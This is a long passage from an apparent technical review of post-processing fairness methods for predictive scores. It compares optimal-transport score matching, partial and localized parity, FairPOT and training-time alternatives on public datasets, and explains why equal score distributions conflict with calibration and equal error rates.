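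The smallest group's scores moved almost three times as far as the largest group's, by 1.58 compared with 0.54 (root mean square). The weights largely explain this. When only two groups move toward each other, the weighted sum of squared score changes is smallest if they move in inverse proportion to their sizes. The sample used to fit the map contained 51% from the largest group and 20% from the smallest, a ratio of 2.6. The smallest group's members gained most because it was also the lowest-scoring group, and they would have lost most if it had been the highest-scoring. This simulation used a single split of the data, so the exact figures could easily differ in another run.

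Partial matching had a smaller advantage in a simulated yes-or-no task with 4,000 people. Wang and colleagues clipped the scores on the log-odds scale. One intermediate limit reduced the largest held-out gap by 35% and lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%. The strictest setting reduced the gap by 83% and lowered accuracy to 70.2%. The intermediate limit therefore achieved about 42% of the strictest setting's gap reduction with 32% of its accuracy loss. The smaller advantage is plausible because accuracy depends on how many decisions change, not on squared distances, but this result also comes from one split of the data.

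### Incomes in California

Wang and colleagues also predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 working adults in the 2018 American Community Survey. Their model, a set of boosted decision trees, used nine features, including age, education, occupation and weekly hours. They used race to define the groups but not as a feature.

For white and non-white adults, the original model explained 58.2% of the variance in log income, and the average gap between the groups at the same rank was 0.187 on held-out people. Full matching removed more than 90% of this gap and reduced the explained variance by only 0.78 percentage points. An employer with similar data would therefore have little reason to match the distributions only in part.

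With the tolerance at 48% of the original gap, about half of the held-out gap remained, and the method avoided about 62% of the loss in explained variance, less than the 73% predicted by the θ² rule. Part of the shortfall comes from the look-up by estimated rank, which slightly changes everyone's score even when the permitted gap is almost as large as the original one. Explained variance was 58.17% without the look-up and 58.09% at the loosest setting that used it. If the loss is measured from 58.09%, the 48% tolerance avoided about 69% of it.

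The researchers then compared white, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, but at every tolerance the largest gap in the held-out data was between Black and Asian adults. An employer that compared each minority only with the majority would have missed this gap. Full matching reduced the explained variance by 0.99 percentage points.

### Moving only the top scores

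The methods described so far adjust scores throughout the distribution. FairPOT, by Liu and colleagues, fully matches the top share λ of the disadvantaged group to the other group's scores and leaves all other scores unchanged. Unlike demographic parity, the kind of fairness it aims for depends on outcomes.

A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The cross-group version, xAUC, takes the two people from different groups:

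xAUC(A→B) = P(a person in A with the outcome outscores a person in B without it).

The disparity is the absolute difference between xAUC(A→B) and xAUC(B→A). Liu and colleagues call a group disadvantaged if its members with the outcome are less likely to outscore the other group's members without it.

Suppose the top three applicants in A and the top two in B would do well in the job. The three from A outscore all three weak applicants from B, so xAUC(A→B) is 1. The two from B scored 0.50 and 0.70, and the two weak applicants from A scored 0.30 and 0.50. The applicants from B win three of the four comparisons and tie one, which doesn't count as a win, so xAUC(B→A) is 0.75.

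| Share of B moved | New scores in B | xAUC disparity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| λ = 1 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.96 |

Moving the top two helps because both would do well and the model had underrated them. Moving everyone also raises a weak group B applicant's score to 0.60, the same as a strong group A applicant's. Liu and colleagues justify starting at the top on the grounds that the employer doesn't know who would do well, but the highest scorers are the most likely to. The argument fails if the model ranks people poorly within the disadvantaged group.

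FairPOT can compute the matched scores without outcome data, but choosing λ by AUC and xAUC requires it. An employer that hasn't observed how past applicants performed therefore can't tune λ this way.

### FairPOT's tests and running times

Liu and colleagues tested FairPOT on four datasets, with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, as the original model. They compared FairPOT with Jiang and colleagues' full matching method, a method that passes the disadvantaged group's scores through an S-shaped curve, and xOrder, which directly reorders people across groups to balance AUC against disparity.

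| Dataset and outcome | People or records | Disadvantaged group | FairPOT | xOrder | Full matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3,000 | One simulated group | 0.4 s | 3.7 s | 0.01 s |
| Bank marketing, takes out a deposit | 45,211 | Over 25 | 54 s | 277 s | 0.08 s |
| COMPAS, reoffends within two years | 7,214 | Women | 2.0 s | 20 s | 0.02 s |
| Clinical records, autism diagnosis | 43,945 | Female patients | 361 s | 2,126 s | 0.26 s |

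On the first three datasets, FairPOT had a higher AUC than the alternatives at every level of disparity. On the autism records, it did better over most of the range, but full matching reached a lower disparity, with a substantial loss of AUC. The comparison favours FairPOT somewhat, because Liu and colleagues tried eleven values of λ and drew the frontier through the best test results, while full matching has only one setting. Some values of λ gave both a worse AUC and a worse disparity than no adjustment.

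The researchers also tested a version limited to the highest-scoring people, the top 10% for autism and the top 30% for the other datasets. On the three real datasets, accuracy rose and disparity fell within this range at almost every setting, compared with the original XGBoost scores. But the researchers had first trained a new neural network to rank people well near the top. For autism, the new network alone raised the accuracy measure from 0.633 to 0.749, so the adjustment doesn't account for all of the improvement.

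FairPOT's running time is probably due more to the software than to the method. Liu and colleagues compute the distance between each person in one group and each person in the other, then solve a general matching problem. When each person has a single score, sorting both groups by score gives the same matching almost immediately.

As a further check, they moved the advantaged group's scores towards the disadvantaged group's instead. This barely changed the trade-off between AUC and disparity, although the direction matters a great deal to the people whose scores move.

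### Broken order at the cut-off

Moving only some of a group's scores can change the order within the group. In the example with λ = 0.4, B's applicants with 0.40 and 0.50 end up at 0.40 and 0.80, which keeps their order but widens the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.40. FairPOT interpolates for new people, so a new applicant with 0.45 receives 0.60, and small errors in the original score near the cut-off become four times as large.

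If the disadvantaged group has the higher scores, partial matching can reverse the order of some of its applicants. Liu and colleagues explicitly allow for a disadvantaged group with higher scores, for example where a model overrates older people's financial risk. Suppose A is the group to adjust and B supplies the target. A's top two applicants fall from 0.80 and 0.90 to 0.50 and 0.70, while the applicant with 0.60 keeps that score and overtakes the one who had 0.80. Among new applicants in A who originally score between 0.60 and 0.80, a higher original score leads to a lower final one.

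The map preserves the order of scores only if the lowest matched score is at least as high as the highest unchanged score. An employer can check this for each λ before using the map.

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, avoid the reversal by building the cut-off into the formula. They require equal distributions only above a chosen score α, with the same share p of each group at or below it. A person whose rank is p or lower receives their original score or α, whichever is lower. A person with a higher rank receives the barycenter score or a score just above α, whichever is higher. Nobody at or below rank p can therefore overtake anybody above it.

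With equally large groups, α = 0.55 and p = 0.6, the new scores are 0.30, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 in A and 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.80 in B. The selection rates now agree at every threshold from 0.55 upwards, with 45% of the squared cost of full matching. However, the scores are unevenly distributed around the cut-off, with nobody in B between 0.40 and 0.65. If the employer wanted to select three from each group, the third-highest applicants' barycenter score of 0.50 would be too low, so both would be moved to just above 0.55. Le Nhat and colleagues found both effects in their simulation, with a gap below the cut-off in one group and a cluster just above it in the other.

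Further tests of the method used data on law students' grades, crime rates in American communities and Californian house values. Lowering α extended parity to more of the distribution, which raised prediction error and reduced the overall gap between the groups. An employer can let the method choose the p that adds the least prediction error, but a fixed p is more useful when the employer has a set number of places to fill.

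### Parity only at chosen levels

A regulator or an employer may care about a few points on the scale rather than the whole upper range. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* gives as examples pay-gap reports, which compare medians and quartiles, and lender audits, which compare approval rates at the cut-offs in use. The method lets the employer list thresholds z₁, z₂ and so on, and the share of every group that should score at or below each one.

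It restricts the new scores to a grid of possible values. For a person in group s with original score x, it picks the value y that minimises

p_s(y − x)² + Σ λ_{s,m} 1{y ≤ z_m}.

The first part penalises changes to the score. The second adds a penalty λ_{s,m}, which may be negative, whenever y is at or below the threshold z_m. A positive λ_{s,m} moves scores up across the threshold, and a negative one moves them down. Only scores close to the threshold cross it, because for those further away the penalty for moving would exceed the size of λ_{s,m}. The employer fits the λ_{s,m} values on stored scores and group labels until each group has the required share at each threshold.

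Suppose the employer wants two of five applicants from each group to score above 0.55. The applicant from A with 0.60 drops to 0.55, the applicant from B with 0.50 rises to just above it, and no other scores change. The total squared change in scores is about a thirtieth of that under full matching. But at a threshold of 0.45 the selection rates are still 80% and 40%, and the average gap over all thresholds falls only from 24 to 22 percentage points. With a single threshold, the method selects the same people as separate group thresholds would, so its advantage is that it can handle several thresholds together.

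The employer can also require the groups to have equal shares at each threshold without fixing the share in advance, or require equal shares throughout a range. Adding thresholds makes the requirement stricter, and placing one at every grid value gives full matching. In simulations with 4,000 people, repeated 30 times, and on the data about crime in American communities, using a few thresholds reduced the gaps where the researchers imposed parity and generally distorted the predictions less than full matching did.

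The number of grid values also involves a trade-off. With K grid values and N people in the reference sample, the loss of accuracy from rounding shrinks like 1/K, but the bound on the remaining disparity contains a term K²/N. The paper suggests making K about the cube root of N, which gives only 22 possible scores for 10,000 people. Its simulations used 201 values with at most 4,000 people, so K²/N was above 10. The good results in those simulations are therefore experimental evidence only, without support from the bound.

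The paper warns that badly chosen levels can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, and that an organisation could use the method for superficial compliance. A lender audited at one cut-off could equalise approvals there but leave large differences between groups in who qualifies for its best rates. The paper recommends publishing the chosen levels, testing how the results change under other choices, and checking error rates and smaller subgroups. It also notes that decisions can become erratic near a cut-off, where a tiny difference in the original score may change the decision a person receives.

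## Fairness gained and accuracy lost in offline tests

Researchers test matching on stored records with known outcomes. Using held-out people, they compare the original and matched scores on how well they predict those outcomes and how much they differ between groups.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually measure error as the share of people the model misclassifies at a threshold of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues also average this share over 100 evenly spaced thresholds. For amounts such as grades, researchers use mean squared error. They measure the gap between groups either as the average difference in selection rates over all thresholds or as the largest difference at any threshold.

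The largest difference is hard to interpret in a small test because it is measured at the threshold where chance separated the groups most. Two groups of 100 people drawn from the same distribution will show a largest difference of about 12 percentage points on average, so a difference of that size in a small test is compatible with a perfect match.

### Four public datasets

Jiang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of four public datasets and matched the groups' scores to the Wasserstein-1 barycenter. With the Adult data, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups are Black women, Black men, white women and white men. With German Credit, it predicts whether a loan applicant is a good risk, and the groups are people over 30 and everyone else. With Communities and Crime, it predicts whether an American community is among the 30% with the highest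 crime rates, and the communities are grouped by racial make-up. The fourth dataset is the bank marketing data already described.

Their measure sums the average gaps over all pairs of groups, so the last column of the table shows that sum divided by the number of pairs.

| Dataset | Groups | Test cases | Error at 0.5 | Summed gap | Average gap per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 | 16,281 | 14.2% → 17.4% | 0.806 → 0.042 | 13.4 → 0.7 points |
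| German Credit | 2 | 330 | 24.8% → 25.8% | 0.103 → 0.023 | 10.3 → 2.3 points |
| Bank marketing | 5 | 8,238 | 9.4% → 10.0% | 0.610 → 0.062 | 6.1 → 0.6 points |
| Communities and Crime | 8 | 499 | 11.6% → 32.1% | 7.649 → 0.680 | 27.3 → 2.4 points |

On the Adult data, matching removed 95% of the gap and caused about three extra errors per 100 people. On the bank data, it removed 90% and caused fewer than one extra error per 100. On German Credit, the model made errors on about three more people after matching, which is too few to tell whether matching made it less accurate.

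Across thresholds, shifting each group's scores to equalise selection at 0.5 did much worse than matching. On the Adult data, the shift raised the summed gap from 0.806 to 1.058 and the average error from 19.8% to 28.9%, compared with 21.4% after matching. At 0.5, the shift produced 16.5% errors, slightly fewer than matching, so an employer that will always use this threshold gains no accuracy by matching the whole distribution. The published gap at 0.5 after the shift, 0.327, is probably a misprint. The shift is meant to close this gap, and matching to the pooled target, which had the same error rate, left a gap of only 0.032.

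### Why the crime predictions failed

An error of 32.1% on the crime data is no better than that of a rule that never flags any community. About 30% of communities count as high-crime, so that rule is wrong about 30% of the time.

The main reason is probably that recorded crime differs greatly between the groups. In Chzhen and colleagues' version of the same data, the average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 in communities with a larger Black population and 0.13 in the others. A model that has to flag equal shares of both groups will flag many communities with little recorded crime and miss many with a lot.

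The way the groups were formed may have made this worse. Jiang and colleagues split the communities at the median for each of four racial groups, which gives eight groups. If these overlap, every community belongs to four of them and has four different ranks, but the method's theory assumes that each case belongs to only one group. Overfitting is another possible cause. The model had 135 attributes and only 1,495 communities to learn from, and the map seems to come from the same communities, so the map may have fitted new communities badly.

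The remaining gap of 0.680 averages 2.4 percentage points per pair, which chance alone could produce. Even with 250 test communities in each of two groups, selection rates near 30% would typically differ by about 4 points by chance.

### Predicting grades and crime rates

Chzhen and colleagues tested their procedure for the Wasserstein-2 barycenter on five datasets where the model predicts a number. One was the crime data, this time with two groups and the crime rate itself as the outcome. The other four contained the grades of 20,649 American law students, the grades of participants in a national survey of young Americans, the final grades of 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools, and the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa. The groups were based on race in the first three datasets and on gender in the last two. The researchers trained on 70% of each dataset,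 tested on the rest, and repeated this 30 times.

The next table gives results for random forests. Each cell shows squared error followed by the largest gap. The middle column shows results for a competing method by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, which builds parity into training.

| Dataset | Original forest | Trained for parity | Matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
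| Law students | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| Youth survey | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| Portuguese schools | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| University of Genoa | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

Matching removed at least 80% of the largest gap on every dataset and raised the squared error by between 14% and 65%. The rise was largest on the crime data. In theory, matching the best possible predictions adds p_A p_B W2² to the squared error. The two groups of communities are nearly equal in size and their average crime rates differ by 0.22. If the predictions differ by this much at every rank, the added error is 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012, close to the observed rise of 0.013. A better map could hardly have avoided this loss, because it comes from requiring equal distributions when the recorded outcomes are so different. When groups are closer together,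 the loss can be small, as in Wang and colleagues' study of Californian incomes.

The law school result is harder to explain, because the squared error rose by 0.018 although the groups' predictions were already similar. By the same formula, matching could add this much only if the groups' predicted grades at some rank were at least 0.65 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which is implausible with a largest gap of 0.11. Some of the loss probably comes from something else, such as the choice of model settings. Among the settings with an error within about 10% of the best, Chzhen and colleagues chose the one with the smallest gap.

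Some of the gaps in the table also look too small. The Portuguese data leave about 195 pupils for each test, so even perfectly matched groups should show a largest gap of about 0.12 by chance, but the table lists 0.02 for matching and 0.07 for the rival method. The researchers may have calculated the gap differently from their written definition, or used the test pupils' scores when fitting. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but an employer shouldn't expect gaps this small when scoring new people.

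### Comparison with methods that change the training

Chzhen and colleagues ran similar comparisons with two other kinds of model. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, matching left the smallest gap, and in 14 it had the largest error of any fairness method. The methods may therefore simply have stopped at different points on a similar trade-off between gap and error. The researchers tested only full matching. By the θ² rule for partial matching, setting θ to 0.83 would lower matching's error on the crime data to the rival's 0.029, but we can't tell from the table which method would then have the smaller gap.

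Jiang and colleagues also tried adding the Wasserstein-1 distance to the training objective as a penalty. On the Adult data, the penalty left about the same summed gap as matching (0.044 compared with 0.042). It led to more errors at a threshold of 0.5 (19.9% compared with 17.4%) but slightly fewer on average across thresholds. On German Credit and the crime data, the penalty gave smaller summed gaps than matching, but its gap at 0.5 was exactly zero on both, which suggests that the model made the same decision about every test case. Its error on the crime data was 31.3%, close to that of a rule that flags nobody. Such a rule always achieves parity, so a small gap means little unless the model's error is clearly below the rule's.

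More recently, Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with full matching to the Wasserstein-2 barycenter in *OT-FairBoost*. Their method trains boosted decision trees with a penalty on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups' scores. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The income data cover 34,003 people in Tennessee.

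| Task and measures | Original model | Full matching | OT-FairBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex: AUC, gap in selection rates | 0.885, 18.5 points | 0.868, 0.0 points | 0.875, 1.4 points |
| Income, by ethnicity: AUC, largest gap | 0.884, 20.2 points | 0.872, 7.8 points | 0.881, 4.2 points |
| Crime rates: average absolute error, largest gap | 9.0, 67.0 points | 14.0, 5.9 points | 13.3, 9.7 points |

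Shilova and colleagues conclude that their method offers the best trade-off between accuracy and parity. The evidence is strongest for the ethnic groups, where their method had a higher AUC and a smaller gap. For men and women, the conclusion depends on how much weight each goal gets. Their combined score gives accuracy three quarters of the weight and parity one quarter, and their method scored 81.4 against 80.7 for matching. With equal weights, both methods would score about 87. Matching's gap of 0.0 between the sexes should also be treated with caution, because chance alone should leave a gap of about one point in test sets of this size. The researchers may have computed the ranks within the test set, or nobody may have passed the threshold.

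On FairJob, a dataset of more than a million records of responses to job advertisements, matching reduced the gap in selection rates from 1.35 to 0.99 percentage points and barely changed the AUC. OT-FairBoost left the gap at 1.3 points but raised the AUC from 0.794 to 0.820. It also raised the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one from 81% to 94%, compared with 85% for matching. OT-FairBoost did better on the ratio despite the larger gap because it selected far more people, which made the gap smaller relative to the selection rates.

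OT-FairBoost requires retraining the model but, unlike matching, doesn't need a new person's group label.

Researchers can also apply the same mathematics to a model's inputs before training. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compared several ways of moving groups' features onto a barycenter and found a similar trade-off. Methods that worked directly from the sample tended to give better parity but lower accuracy, while neural-network methods tended to keep accuracy but leave a gap between groups.

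### Tests of thresholds and error rates

In the largest comparison of post-processing with other methods, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from American census surveys. They studied equal error rates rather than matched score distributions, so the goal was for each group to have the same chance of selection among people with the same outcome. Their post-processing method needs outcome data to set a separate threshold for each group.

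Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers often applied it to a weaker model than the one other methods used. They also required it to equalise error rates exactly, while allowing the other methods to leave a gap. To correct for the first problem, Cruz and Hardt measured how good the underlying scores were in each model trained for fairness, by choosing the group thresholds that made the model as accurate as possible, regardless of fairness. They then picked the model with the most accurate scores, adjusted its thresholds to allow various gaps in error rates, and compared it with all the other models at the same gap.

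On every dataset, this single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. On three of the five main datasets, however, the best scores came from a model trained with another fairness method. The result therefore supports adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model available, regardless of its training method.

This is only indirect evidence for score matching. Cruz and Hardt tested thresholds that equalise error rates, which usually leaves selection rates unequal, so those thresholds would select different people than matching would. Still, the theoretical explanation is similar. If a model's predictions are close to the best possible, adjusting them afterwards is close to the best way to equalise error rates, and Chzhen and colleagues' theorem supports a similar conclusion for equalising score distributions under squared error. Both arguments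 are weaker when the model's predictions are poor.

Broad benchmarks seldom include full matching. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) lists eight benchmarks, including its own, and four of them have no post-processing method. Its own has one, which sets a separate threshold for each group. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which tests fairness methods on privacy-protected synthetic data, includes post-processing methods that aim to equalize error rates. An employer can't infer from a general ranking of post-processing methods how well matching would perform.

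Other studies use related techniques but equalise something different. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2023), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, use optimal transport to turn scores directly into decisions, so that each decision goes to an equal share of every group. Their method reduced disparity on all their tasks, but a gap remained when they sorted people of five races into five income brackets, which they suspect was because the smaller groups had too little data. Arévalo and Oliva, who average the model's scores under both group labels, reduced the gap in selection rates by at most 38% across three datasets and changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. Full matching on the Adult data reduced the gap much more but also lost much more accuracy.

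FairPOT's results belong in a different category again, because they concern xAUC.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these tests measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may contain the same bias that matching is supposed to correct. If an employer's performance ratings understate the quality of group B's work, adjusting the model's scores to correct for this will appear to reduce accuracy.

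The formula for partial matching gives the size of this effect. In the running example with equal groups, suppose that bias explains the whole gap and that the ratings contain the same bias. A test against the ratings would show that matching adds 0.015 to the squared error, even though matching would reduce the error measured against people's true performance by 0.015.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness often acknowledge this possibility but rarely measure the bias in their outcome data. One way round the problem is to start with fair data and add bias artificially. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes such an experiment, in which a model trained on the biased data with a fairness method predicted the original, fair outcomes better than a model trained without one. But the paper shows that the benefit depends on how the bias arose. Equalising selection rates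 doesn't necessarily undo biased records, even if the groups' true rates are equal.

A correction fitted on biased data can also make decisions worse. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) simulated bias in the features and set group thresholds to equalise error rates on the biased data. As the bias grew, decisions in one of the groups moved further from the best possible ones. Retraining the model to equalise error rates kept decisions close to the best possible ones at most levels of bias. The test equalised error rates rather than score distributions, but it suggests that parity on biased data may not bring decisions closer to the truth.

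Few real datasets include both biased and less biased outcomes. Defrance and colleagues use one that covers 856 pupils. They train models on people's guesses about how the pupils would do at school and test them on how the pupils actually did. A similar test of full matching would be more informative than another test on the Adult data, although actual school results may also reflect some bias.

### Old datasets and no live decisions

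Much of the evidence comes from a few old datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that researchers most often used Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, a set of American criminal records, and advised scepticism towards broad claims about real situations based on them. The Adult data come from the 1994 census, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019). German Credit covers only 1,000 people and dates from 1973 to 1975. Cruz and Hardt say that errors in its coding make it impossible to recover a person's sex, and they avoided COMPAS because of problems in how its data were gathered. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) warns that repeated use of the same data may steer research away from the social realities it is meant to address. The larger census datasets that Cruz and Hardt used are more recent, but employers and lenders don't make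 decisions by predicting whether a person in a census survey earns more than $50,000.

Offline tests also don't include live decisions. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) reviewed 95 studies and found only seven that dealt with deployment. In a stored dataset, the outcome is already fixed, and researchers assume that everyone above the threshold is selected. But a recruiter may overrule the adjusted scores or give them less weight than an interview. If so, equal scores won't necessarily produce equal hiring rates, and the measured loss of accuracy may not affect whom the employer hires.

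## What equal score distributions leave unequal

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 in A and 20 in B are qualified, meaning they would do well in the job. Within each group, the model scores every qualified applicant above every unqualified one. After matching, the employer sets a threshold that selects 35 people from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of all applicants | 35 of 100 (35%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
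| Selected, out of the qualified | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Selected, out of the unqualified | 0 of 50 (0%) | 15 of 80 (18.75%) |
| Qualified, out of the selected | 35 of 35 (100%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |

The selection rates are equal, but qualified applicants have a 30% chance of rejection if they come from A and none if they come from B. All 15 qualified applicants the employer rejects come from A, and all 15 unqualified applicants it selects come from B. The model's ranking did not cause these errors, since the employer could have filled the same 70 places with the 70 qualified applicants by using a separate threshold for each group.

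Changing the common threshold cannot bring the total below 30 mistakes. If the employer selects 20 people from each group, it makes no mistakes in B but rejects 30 qualified people from A. Selecting 50 from each avoids mistakes in A but accepts 30 unqualified people from B. The total is also 30 for any number in between, and higher for any number outside that range. For example, selecting ten from each group means rejecting 40 qualified people from A and ten from B.

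### The base-rate bound

The number 30 comes from the difference between the groups' base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if any model selects two groups at equal rates, the groups' error rates add up to at least this difference.

Let r be the common selection rate, π_A and π_B the base rates, and e_A and e_B the shares of each group that the employer misjudges. If the employer made no mistakes in a group, the share selected would equal the share qualified. Each mistake changes the number selected by one person, so the two shares can't differ by more than the error rate:

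|π_A − r| ≤ e_A and |r − π_B| ≤ e_B.

Adding these gives

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − r| + |r − π_B| ≥ |π_A − π_B|,

which is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 in the example. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 15% or more. Since matching equalises selection rates at every threshold, the bound also applies at every threshold.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, even if one is tiny. Suppose B makes up 10% of the pool and the employer selects half of each group. If it makes no mistakes in A and misjudges 30% of B, its overall error rate is 3%. An employer that checks only overall accuracy would miss the high error rate in B.

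Partial matching lowers the minimum. If the selection rates still differ by g, the same argument gives |π_A − π_B| − g. In the example, leaving a gap of 15 percentage points would halve the minimum to 0.15.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested how making score distributions almost equal affects error rates. They matched the distributions during training, by aligning the models' internal representations of the two groups, so their results are only indirect evidence about adjusting finished scores. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, and widened the difference in base rates by removing half of the positive cases from one group.

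On a Dutch benchmark dataset, matching score distributions reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.30 to 0.01, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The gap in error rates grew on four of the five tabular datasets. It shrank from 0.15 to 0.11 on the fifth, COMPAS, and roughly halved on both X-ray tasks. Matching may narrow the gap when the original model exaggerates the difference between two groups, since that can make its error rates unequal.

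### One score, two meanings

Suppose the original scores are calibrated within groups and the employer maps B's scores onto A's distribution. In the earlier example, an applicant from B with a score of 0.50 then receives 0.80. Half of the applicants from B with that original score would do well in the job, and they are no more likely to do well after the adjustment. Among applicants from A with 0.80, whose scores haven't changed, 80% would do well. If the employer hires ten people from B at 0.80 and expects eight to do well, typically five will.

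The Wasserstein-2 barycenter has the same defect, but a routine check that pools the groups can miss it. If the groups are equally large, applicants at rank 0.8 now score 0.65 in both groups, although 80% of those from A and 50% of those from B would do well. Together, 65% of them would do well, which matches the score. This holds at every rank because the barycenter weights each group's original score by the group's share of the people at that rank. The scores therefore stay calibrated for the population as a whole but not for either group, so the employer has to check each group separately.

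In the tests by Parikh and colleagues, aligning the distributions also made calibration less equal. They measured how far each group's average score was from its actual outcome rate. The difference between the two groups on this measure rose from 0.02 to 0.23 on the Adult data and from 0.22 to 0.44 on the Dutch data. If the average scores are exactly equal, this difference equals the difference in outcome rates, so no choice of target distribution can reduce it.

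Miscalibration may also lead decision-makers to undo the match. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that if the same score corresponds to different probabilities in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group. A recruiter who notices that high scorers from group B succeed less often may discount their scores. The employer can at least keep the original scores for tasks that need probabilities, such as forecasting how many new hires will succeed.

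### Which fairness criteria conflict with matching

Three criteria for scores appear in most of this debate:

- **Independence** means that the groups have the same score distribution. It is another name for strong demographic parity, the aim of matching.
- **Separation** means that the groups have the same score distribution among people with the same outcome. Qualified applicants then have equal chances of selection at any threshold, and so do unqualified applicants.
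- **Sufficiency** means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups. Scores calibrated within groups satisfy it.

When base rates differ, no two of these can hold together except in degenerate cases. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give short proofs for all three pairs:

| Pair | Scores that satisfy both | Does the conflict affect matching? |
|---|---|---|
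| Independence and separation | Only scores that carry no information about the outcome | Yes |
| Independence and sufficiency | None | Yes |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect predictions | No |

For independence and separation, it is enough to look at one threshold. Let t be the share of qualified people selected and f the share of unqualified people selected. A group's selection rate is

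r = πt + (1 − π)f.

If r, t and f are the same in both groups but π differs, then t must equal f. Qualified and unqualified people would have the same chance of selection at every threshold, so the employer would do no better using the scores than choosing at random.

Independence and sufficiency conflict for much the same reason that matching and calibration do. If each score had the same outcome rate in both groups, and the groups had identical score distributions, their base rates would also be identical.

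The best-known dispute concerns the third pair. American courts use the COMPAS tool to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, it wrongly classified 44.9% of Black offenders and 23.5% of white offenders as dangerous, according to figures Lippert-Rasmussen cites in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. The company that sells the tool replied that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Neither side asked for equal score distributions, and matching them would not have met either side's demand.

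The conflicts with matching are also hard to avoid by weakening the criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues show that an employer that only shifts group B's scores until the two groups' averages agree still loses calibration within groups.

An employer can still combine equal selection rates with equal chances for qualified applicants if the chances of unqualified applicants may differ. In the opening example, it could select 14 of B's 20 qualified applicants and 21 of the 80 unqualified ones. It would then select 35 people from each group, including 70% of the qualified people in each. But it would have to reject six qualified applicants from B in favour of unqualified ones, which a map that preserves order never does.

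The result for independence and separation also depends on the outcome being yes or no. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) states that the two can coexist under strict conditions when there are more than two outcomes. A small example supports this, although Parikh and colleagues say the two criteria can't coexist if base rates differ. Suppose an employer rates work as poor, adequate or excellent, with shares of 25%, 50% and 25% in group A and 45%, 10% and 45% in group B. The model gives a high score to all excellent workers, half of the adequate ones and none of the poor ones. In both groups, 50% of people get a high score, and people with the same rating have the same chance of one, though real data are unlikely to balance this exactly.

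Smola and Smola also prove, more generally, that if the two groups' data differ at all, any finite list of comparisons can come out equal while some other comparison doesn't. An employer therefore can't establish fairness by adding more checks, and has to judge which inequalities matter for the decision at hand.

### Errors in the order within a group

The opening example assumed a perfect ranking. Now suppose the model ranks A perfectly but B poorly, perhaps because the training data contained few people from B. B's top 35 include only ten of its 20 qualified applicants. Matching still selects 35 people from each group, but the employer selects half of B's qualified applicants, compared with 70% of A's. It also selects 25 of B's 80 unqualified applicants. The two groups' error rates add up to 50%, above the minimum of 30%.

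Matching can't correct this, because it preserves each group's order whether that order is right or wrong. B's ten overlooked applicants rise with the rest of their group but stay behind the same members of it. Even a model that ordered B at random would give perfect parity after matching. To find such a problem, an employer has to test how well the scores rank people within each group, which requires outcome data.

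A model can also rank people wrongly within a group although its scores are calibrated overall. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, illustrate this with rates that fit the following numbers:

| Score | Qualified women | Qualified men | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| 0.8 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

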